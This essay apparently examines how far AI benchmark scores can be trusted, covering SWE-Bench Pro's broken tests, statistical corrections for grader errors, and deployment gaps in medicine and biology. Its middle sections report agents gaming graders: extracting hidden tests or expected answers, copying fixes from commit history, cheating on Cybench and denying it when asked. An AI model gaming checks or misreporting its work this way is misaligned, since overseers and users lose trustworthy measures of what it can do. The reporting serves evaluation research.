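OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues, who introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), designed it to be harder and less exposed to leaks. It has 1,865 tasks, and the original fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. The 731 public tasks and 858 of the private ones come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. The researchers expected these licences to keep the code out of commercial training data. The remaining 276 tasks use private code bought from startups. In February, OpenAI found some contamination in the public tasks, though much less than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

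To make the tests fairer, people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements and any function names the tests relied on. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions, although the additions also give the model more information about what to build.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The audit, which used Claude for the analysis, found that the most common fault was tests that checked too little. One task asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both tests supplied an address. In another task, the original programmer had made a mistake and written tests that required it, so a correct solution would fail.

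Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise came from elicitation. Deng and colleagues report the same starting figure for GPT-5 at medium effort with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort, they report 25.9% under the same limit and 41.8% in their main results, where they do not mention a cost limit. Starting from 41.8% removes about a third of the rise. The remaining 38 points are still far more than the six-point rise on Verified over six months.

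In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those 286 then went through two parallel reviews.

In the first review, AI agents could inspect the project's code, run the tests and study why models had failed. This helped them judge whether a programmer could work out an unstated detail from nearby code or had no way to infer it. Several agents checked each task independently, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken. In the second, five software engineers assessed each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.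 Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to the total.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the task never specified. They reject working solutions and depress scores.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer. They also depress scores.
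- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature. They let incomplete work pass and inflate scores.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. They depress scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space and the test expected two.

Subtracting 30% from a model's score would be a serious mistake, because most of the faulty tasks depress scores. The engineers chose low coverage, which inflates scores, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review put it at 4.1%. Faults that depress scores were the main fault in 24.7% of tasks by the engineers' count and 23.3% by the agents'.

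The best score was already 80.3%, above the roughly 77% that models could reach if those tasks were impossible to pass fairly. In November 2026, LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* page listed Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 as 93.0%. A model that fails only 7% of tasks must pass most of the supposedly unfair ones. It might infer the missing details from the surrounding code, remember the original fix or, as some models did, copy it from the project's history. Only inferring the details would help with new work, and the score doesn't show which method a model used.

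### Correcting for grader errors

To correct a benchmark score for broken tasks, a forecaster needs to know how often the grader passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones. The share of broken tasks alone is not enough. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

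Let $p$ be the share of tasks that a model really solves, $a$ the rate at which wrong answers pass, and $b$ the rate at which right answers fail. The headline score $s$ is made up of right answers that pass and wrong answers that pass:

$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Solving for $p$ gives the true success rate:

$$p = \frac{s-a}{1-a-b}$$

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has lenient tests that pass 20% of wrong answers and fail 5% of right ones. A score of 60% then implies a true success rate of (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 53%. If a second hypothetical benchmark has stricter tests that pass 5% of wrong answers and fail 15% of right ones, a score of 80% implies a true rate of (0.80 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 94%.

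Correcting for grader errors lowers scores below $a/(a+b)$ and raises scores above it. On the strict benchmark that threshold is 25%, so the grader overstates a very weak model's score and understates a strong model's.

If the error rates stay constant, the formula also makes every gain larger than the measured one. A rise of 10 points on the strict benchmark implies a true rise of 12.5. Random grader errors shrink measured gains, so a forecaster who slows the trend to allow for them is correcting in the wrong direction.

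But the error rates may change as models do. Suppose a model really solves 60% of tasks, and 5% of wrong answers pass. The tests fail 25% of its right answers because it can't guess the names they require, so it scores 47%. A later model is no better at programming but remembers most of those names, so the tests fail only 5% of its right answers, and it scores 59%. Correcting the later score with the old error rates would make this 12-point rise, which came entirely from memory, look like a 17-point gain in skill.

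Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had a language model judge attempts by ten AI configurations at 30 random Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Pro's tests passed 8.5% of wrong solutions and failed 24% of correct ones. At these rates, a score of 41.8% implies a true success rate of 49%, but a score of 80.3% implies an impossible 106%, so the rates cannot be right for the model that scored 80.3%.

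They may have been wrong from the start. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and one faulty task can affect every attempt at it. The formula also assumes the second judge makes no mistakes, but here that judge was another language model, run by a company with a competing product to promote. Even modest errors can change the estimate. In the strict example, it is 94% when $b$ is 15%, but it would be 88% if $b$ were 10% and 100% if $b$ were 20%.

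The rates must also come from the same kind of answers as the score. Auditors who examine only failed answers can estimate how many were correct, but not how many passing answers were wrong, so their corrections can only raise the score. A random sample of both passes and failures avoids this. If results for individual tasks are available, dropping the broken tasks and recalculating is often simpler, provided that the auditors chose those tasks without looking at which models passed them.

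Finally, the formula corrects only for the grader's errors. It still counts a memorized fix as correct if the fix works, so the corrected score still includes any gains from contamination. It also counts code as correct if it does what the task asked, but project maintainers often reject code that passes the tests.

### Private, refreshed and newly written tests

Keeping the questions private is the most direct protection against leaks, but it doesn't fully prevent them. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to the companies that run those models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept some extra ones back in case of a leak. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Outsiders can't check a private set for faults until it is released, and OpenAI's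 audit covered only Pro's public tasks.

A lower score on private tasks does not prove that the public ones leaked. GPT-5 scored 15.7% on SWE-Bench Pro's startup tasks, well below its results on the public ones, but the startups' code may have been harder. Deng and colleagues did not match the two sets for difficulty, whereas GSM1k was designed to be as difficult as the original test, GSM8k.

The test setup can affect scores more than whether the tasks are private. The software vendor Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* page gives figures from autumn 2026. On leaderboards run by Scale AI, the company that made Pro, the best model scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private startup tasks. In a collection of developers' own results, the best score was 89.9%, from a different model. That is 28.4 points above Scale's public-task figure, almost three times the 10-point gap between public and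 private tasks. A forecaster who put one figure from each source on the same trend line could mistake a change of setup for progress or decline.

Refreshed benchmarks replace old questions with ones too new for a model to have trained on. Brand and Denain contrast SWE-bench Verified, where half the problems date from 2020 or earlier, with LiveCodeBench, whose makers keep adding problems. But difficulty can change between editions. They mention a related benchmark on which a model did better on problems that appeared after its training data ended. Memorization cannot explain that result, but the newer problems may have been easier. Refreshed benchmarks are therefore better for comparing models in the same month than for measuring trends over several years, unless the makers rerun older models on each new edition.

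Newly written tasks address both leaks and poor tests, but they take much more work. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its authors wrote the tasks from scratch, never submitted the solutions to the projects, and wrote tests that check what the code does rather than how it does it. In Datacurve's own audit, these tests passed 0.3% of wrong solutions and failed 1.1% of correct ones. At these rates, the formula changes a score by less than a point.

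In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. A level discount could not have corrected that ranking, because it lowers every score by the same factor.

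New tasks still need maintenance. Within weeks, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) had to remove unreliable tests and repair tasks that had stopped working properly because other software had changed, although overall results stayed close to the originals. The set has only 113 tasks, so a score near 70% can be off by as much as eight points because of which tasks happened to be included. Fresh tasks also protect against overuse only until developers start choosing between versions of their models by DeepSWE score, after which the best version's result will again include some luck.

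## Agents that exploit the grader

Even a test with new, private and fair questions gives a false score if the model can interfere with the grading. Agents, which are models that run commands and edit files over many steps, have the most opportunity to do so because they often work on the same computer as the grader. METR (2026) calls this cheating, and includes both "exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment" and using strategies the task disallows.

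An agent exploits the grader through its own actions during the test, whereas contamination happens in training and a shortcut relies on a pattern already in the questions. The agent might search the system for the expected answer, alter the program that checks its work, or submit something that makes the checker report a pass. These actions usually appear in the command log, where reviewers can find them, but a memorised answer leaves no such trace.

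Reviewers still have to decide what counts as an exploit attempt. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts one only if the agent carries out the action and its commands show the purpose. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal. Attempts count even if the agent later reversed them or the system blocked them. Reusing public code is allowed. The auditors listed eleven borderline cases but did not count them. In one kind, an agent used an edited copy of a checker to take measurements during development. A benchmark that counted such cases would report a higher rate for the same behaviour.

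### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. The tests used METR's suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR says it usually runs each task six times and uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs. Staff also look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores.

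METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally marks such runs as failures, but this time it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways:

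| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. The 270-hour figure is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers the task suite unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure came from METR's standard method, but it depends heavily on which cheating runs the reviewers caught and on the decision to count them as failures. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different time horizon.

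METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is reasonable, but a forecaster should not add it to the trend as a new data point, because METR reached it partly by assuming that the trend had continued. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

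### How two results can move a horizon from 10 hours to 265

A small invented data set shows how the treatment of a few runs can matter so much. Suppose an agent tries 25 tasks once each. Ten of them take a skilled person one hour, ten take four hours, and five take 16 hours. The agent honestly passes nine of the one-hour tasks, seven of the four-hour tasks and two of the 16-hour tasks. It also gets a pass on two more 16-hour tasks by exploiting the grader. Fitting METR's kind of logistic curve to the results gives these horizons:

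| Treatment of the two exploits | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 10 hours |
| Discarded | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 27 hours |
| Successes | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 265 hours |

When exploits count as failures, the agent's success rate drops steeply between four-hour and 16-hour tasks, and the fitted curve crosses 50% in that range. When they count as successes, the agent does better on the 16-hour tasks than on the four-hour ones. The fitted curve is then nearly flat and still at 71% at 16 hours. It reaches 50% about four doublings beyond that, at a length far longer than any task in the set.

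The same two changes would have mattered much less on shorter tasks. If two of the four-hour failures had become successes and the 16-hour results had stayed at two of five, the horizon would have risen only from 10 hours to 16.

METR's suite has the same weakness among its longest tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Before Sol, *How to game the METR plot* criticised the earlier suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained GPT-5's horizon.

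Exploits are also common on long tasks, where they distort the estimate most. In early 2026, METR assessed the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings.

METR's intervals had been widening even without heavy cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of about five. For Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, the range was 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model had nearly saturated the suite and that few very long tasks remained to distinguish levels of ability. When METR discarded the runs in which Sol exploited the grader, the factor rose to almost 900.

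### What each treatment assumes

An exploited run does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Each of METR's three treatments fills that gap with an assumption. Let $c$ be the share of runs with an exploit, $q$ the success rate on the other runs, and $u$ the share of the exploited runs in which the model would have succeeded honestly. Its honest success rate is then

$$p = (1-c)q + cu$$

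Counting exploits as failures sets $u$ to zero, and counting them as successes sets it to one. Discarding them sets $u$ equal to $q$, as if the model, without cheating, would have done as well on those tasks as it did on the rest.

Suppose two equally able models can each solve five of ten tasks honestly. One never cheats and scores 50%. The other exploits the grader on six tasks, three of which it could have solved, and honestly solves two of the remaining four. Counting its exploits as failures gives it 20%, which greatly understates its ability. Counting them as successes gives it 80%. Discarding them gives two out of four, or 50%, which is correct.

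Discarding the cheating runs gives the right score here only because the model cheated as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it had cheated only on the five tasks it couldn't solve, counting those runs as failures would have given the correct 50%, and discarding them would have given 100%. Real agents probably fall between these cases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the work or appear to complete it. If a model cheats more often on tasks it would otherwise fail, its ability without cheating lies between the "failures" and "discarded" figures. For Sol, that range would be 11 to 71 hours, before allowing for the uncertainty in either figure.

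This range also assumes that the reviewers found every exploit. Suppose they caught only one of the second model's six. Counting detected exploits as failures would then give it a score of 70%, from two honest passes and five missed exploits. That would overstate its ability by 20 points, whereas the same rule understated it by 30 when every exploit was caught. A forecaster therefore can't treat 11.3 hours as a safe lower limit without knowing how good the detection was.

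Which treatment to use depends on the forecast:

- For work that companies will hand to an agent without close supervision, exploits should count as failures. A company that receives software rigged to pass its tests has not received working software, and someone may have to spend time discovering that.
- For the best a model could do, the exploited runs are missing data. The evaluator should close the loophole and run those tasks again, which measures $u$ directly. If that is impossible, the forecaster can use the range between failing and discarding the runs.
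- Counting exploits as successes shows what score the model would get on a leaderboard that nobody audits. The exploits may reveal real skill at finding weaknesses in software, but a model that finds the answer to a 20-hour task in ten minutes has not shown that it can do 20 hours of work.

The rate of cheating on a test may not carry over to everyday use either. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes OpenAI's simulation of Sol on its employees' coding tasks. In about one task in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. That category is narrower than METR's definition of cheating, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the low figure is a reason not to assume that an agent will cheat as often on ordinary jobs as on difficult tests.

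How exploits are scored also affects the trend. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 5.7 hours when METR counted exploits as failures and 13 hours when it counted them as successes, according to a news report by Smith. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the horizon doubled if exploits count as failures and grew more than twentyfold if they count as successes. Neither growth rate is a good estimate of progress in honest work. Counting exploits as failures made Sol look roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured four months earlier, but Sol's horizon would have been longer if it could have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated without cheating.

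### Audits of agent benchmarks

METR had people review suspicious runs, but many benchmark scores get no such review. Some auditors of other agent benchmarks have looked for flaws that an agent could exploit, and others have read the logs to see what agents did. Only reading the logs can show how much exploitation raised a published score.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for flaws in ten popular benchmarks. In seven, the grader could misjudge whether an agent had succeeded, and in seven the tasks were flawed. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which tests customer service, some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent running GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could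 score 100% without finishing any of them.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far graders had overstated results. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatic tests covered too few kinds of input. In WebArena, a test of using websites, faulty answer matching raised scores by 5.2%. Changes to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, reduced overstatement by 33 points. Some of these errors come from lenient tests that accept honest but wrong work, so these figures don't show how often agents cheat. To find loopholes, they recommend looking for agents that succeed on hard tasks but not on easier ones, as the agent did in the invented data set.

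Later work automated the search for flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark and write an exploit for it. The exploit had to work through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. On nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the exploits achieved nearly perfect scores without solving any task. The tool reported 219 flaws, but that count is a poor measure of how vulnerable a score is, because many of the flaws affected only one task, while a single design flaw could expose every task in a benchmark.

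An agent that sets out to cheat could get these near-perfect scores, but they don't help us decide how far to discount a published result, because a model that never looks for the loophole gets the same score whether or not it exists. Wang and colleagues cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' commit history. Counting those as failures would leave about 61%, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

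In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles from the benchmark Cybench, using three different prompts, and checked each of the 1,518 runs individually for cheating. Under the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Counting the cheated passes as failures lowers the average to 26.1%, while discarding them would give about 31%. Cheating inflated a few models' scores much more than average, by up to five times.

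Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in models, access and definitions could all contribute to the gap. Many of the models in the newer study searched the internet for published solutions. The baseline prompt did not forbid this, though a later one did. Success achieved this way is little evidence of how a model would handle a security problem that nobody has solved and published, although some forecasters would consider the searches legitimate because people at work look things up too.

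Asking the models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for reading the logs. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Closing loopholes and publishing exploits

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In the Cybench study, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

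Repairing the benchmark can work better, depending on its original design. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, then attacked it again with their tool. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but the tool often found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share to under 10%, and to zero for WebArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Patches did little where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, because the agent could still interfere with the grading. A forecaster who hears that a benchmark has been patched against a known exploit should therefore ask whether anyone has attacked the repaired version.

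Newer benchmarks do more to separate the agent from the grader. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the tested agent has no access to the held-out test data. A separate agent computes the score with standard code, and an auditing agent, validated against human judgement, checks every run for gaming. In *OWE-Bench*, language models read every run, and people check each exploit the models report. The benchmark publishes the exploit attempts it found and the score each run received, so forecasters can decide for themselves how to treat them.

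METR had already changed or removed some easily exploited tasks when it released the larger suite in January 2026, but Sol found other ways to cheat five months later. METR publishes only the horizon estimates it considers reliable. This may exclude the models that cheat most, in which case the trend describes only the others. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were measuring horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Adding long tasks also reduces the effect of exploits, because each result then has less influence on where the curve crosses 50%.

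A correction for cheating also has to be specific to the model. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan published cheating rates from 25 scenarios designed to reveal this behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Less than six months earlier, another OpenAI model, Sol, had shown the highest rate METR had ever detected in a public model. The two tests differ, but a forecaster who applied Sol's correction to Astra would probably have discounted Astra's scores far too much. Falling cheating rates can also hide progress. If one model scores 60% with the help of undetected exploits and its successor scores 60% without them, the successor is more capable but the headline scores show no improvement.

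## From the laboratory to the field

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound and a model's score is legitimate, the model can do much worse in practice. Some of the best measurements of this gap come from medicine and weather forecasting, where hospitals and weather agencies record what happened after each prediction. Several of the systems measured are older and narrower than today's general models, so the numbers do not transfer directly, but the same problems can affect any system.

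The gap has five parts:

- Different cases: the patients or problems in the field differ from those in the test, or the field needs a different result.
- Poorer inputs: the photograph is blurred, the blood test is missing or the description is vague.
- Human users: someone has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it.
- Workflow: the answer arrives too late, or creates extra work for people who are already busy.
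- Required reliability: the job tolerates fewer errors than the system makes, even though its score is high.

The first four combine roughly by multiplication. Let $g$ be the share of cases in which the system gets inputs it can use and returns an answer, $a$ the share of those answers that are right, and $u$ the share of right answers that reach someone in time and lead to the right action. The share of cases that the system gets right in practice is then

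$$F = g \cdot a \cdot u$$

A benchmark usually measures only $a$, and only on its own cases. Suppose a diagnostic tool scores 95% on a benchmark but 90% on patients in a clinic. It returns an answer for 80% of those patients, and staff act on 80% of its right answers. It then helps in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 58%, of cases, even though each factor is at least 80%. Making every answer correct would raise that only to 64%. The fifth part, reliability, determines whether 58% is good enough, given the harm that wrong answers do.

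### Sepsis that doctors had already noticed

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the same measure used for the pneumonia results, and random guessing scores 0.5.

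*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

The main cause was that Epic and the Michigan team defined a case differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input, so it could detect a doctor's suspicion instead of the disease, much as an X-ray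 network can detect the chest tube instead of the collapsed lung. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted.

Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct by Epic's definition. But a hospital buys such a system to find the patients its doctors would otherwise treat too late. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

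### Poor light and slow internet

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors catch it late. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for review, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's system for detecting the disease was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle return a result within ten minutes, but in Thailand the problem was the photographs.

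Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them about it. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse recalled screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

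If the system had given no result for a fifth of patients and been right about 90% of the others, 72% of all patients would have left with a correct answer. An accuracy figure based only on the images the system accepted would leave out the patients who got no result. Google designed the system to reject poor images, which protects its accuracy on the images it accepts ($a$) but reduces the share of patients who get a result ($g$).

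The system's accuracy held up well. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who checked its work. It caught 91.4% of these cases, and the specialists caught 84.8%. The study left out patients whose eyes could not be photographed, so it provides little evidence about the loss from failed photographs. Still, the evidence from Thailand suggests that image quality and clinic routines were the main obstacles, since the system read usable images as well as a specialist did.

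### When members of the public ask the questions

A team at the University of Oxford isolated the effect of human users by keeping the models and the cases the same. They wrote scenarios describing ten medical conditions and gave them directly to three chatbots, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. Then they asked almost 1,300 volunteers to work through the scenarios, either with one of these chatbots or by some other method, which for most meant a search engine. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the results:

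| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 95% | over 56% |
| Volunteers using chatbots | under 35% | about 44% |

Volunteers who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, so the chatbots appear to have made people slightly worse at diagnosis.

Since $a$ was 95% and $F$ was below 35%, $u$ was at most about 37%, even if every correct diagnosis came from the chatbot. Part of the loss happened before the chatbot answered, because people gave information a little at a time and left things out. Two volunteers described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One said the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly advised getting help at once. The other called it a terrible headache, and the chatbot said it might be a migraine, best treated by resting in a dark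 room. Some volunteers also ignored correct diagnoses.

The gap was about 60 points for naming the condition but only about 12 for choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient deciding whether to call an ambulance. A forecaster who relies only on the fall from 95% to 35% would discount the chatbots' advice on what to do far too heavily. The volunteers were also acting out written scenarios, and people with real symptoms might describe them better, or worse if they were frightened.

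### From the screen to the laboratory bench

In biology, researchers tested models of the same generation alone, with novices at a screen, and with novices in a physical laboratory, so results can be compared across these three settings. By mid-2025, a leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems. Governments worried that such models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

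In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so here too users did not get the models' full performance.

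The advantage shrank much further in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks representing the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

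These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference, because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

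The comparison supports only the conclusion that a large gain on written biology problems came with at most a moderate gain in the laboratory. Dividing 4.16 by 1.42 does not give the discount for physical work, because the two studies had different tasks and a ratio depends on how well people do without help. Since 55.3% managed the cell culture unaided, even a perfect assistant could have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8.

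The trial also gives clues to the cause. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle the equipment. In the cloning task, people with AI requested their materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. In cell culture, at least, the heaviest users of AI succeeded no more often than others.

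Before the trial, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated the benefit of AI, and they also underestimated how hard the work is, expecting almost twice as many people to succeed without AI as actually did. A forecaster who discounted only the models' test scores would have corrected the first error but not the second.

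### Rare conditions and false alarms

Epic's second sepsis model performed as well in the field as Epic had promised, but it was still hard to use. Epic released it in 2022, after criticism of the first model, and let hospitals tune it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. They fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the model had to identify sepsis before the first sign that clinicians suspected it. A forecast that assumed the second model would lose as much performance as the first would have been far too low.

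Yet most of its alarms were false. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The reason is that sepsis is rare. If a model flags a share $s$ of sick patients and a share $f$ of healthy ones, and a share $\pi$ of all patients are sick, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, where 3.5% of patients had sepsis, the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and 6% of those without it. These rates imply that 27% of its alarms would be correct, close to the measured 25%. On a test set in which half the patients had sepsis, 91% of the same model's alarms would be correct. Benchmark builders often include many positive cases so that they can measure detection, and a forecaster who relies on the precision measured on such a test will greatly overestimate precision in the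 field.

Nurses and doctors also need to know when a patient is at risk. If staff respond to each alert by looking for sepsis within the next 12 hours, they face 21 to 35 alerts for every real case. Over a whole hospital stay, the figure falls to between 4 and 8. A hospital could reasonably use the model to draw up a watch list but not to send alerts that interrupt doctors.

The model also misses cases when it lacks inputs. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a setting that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of the total.

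### Hurricane forecasts

AI weather models have come into use much more easily. During a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts every six hours where the storm's center will be and how strong its strongest winds will be, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts, and those of the computer models its staff consult, with what the storms did. In 2025, it used AI weather models in live operations for the first time.

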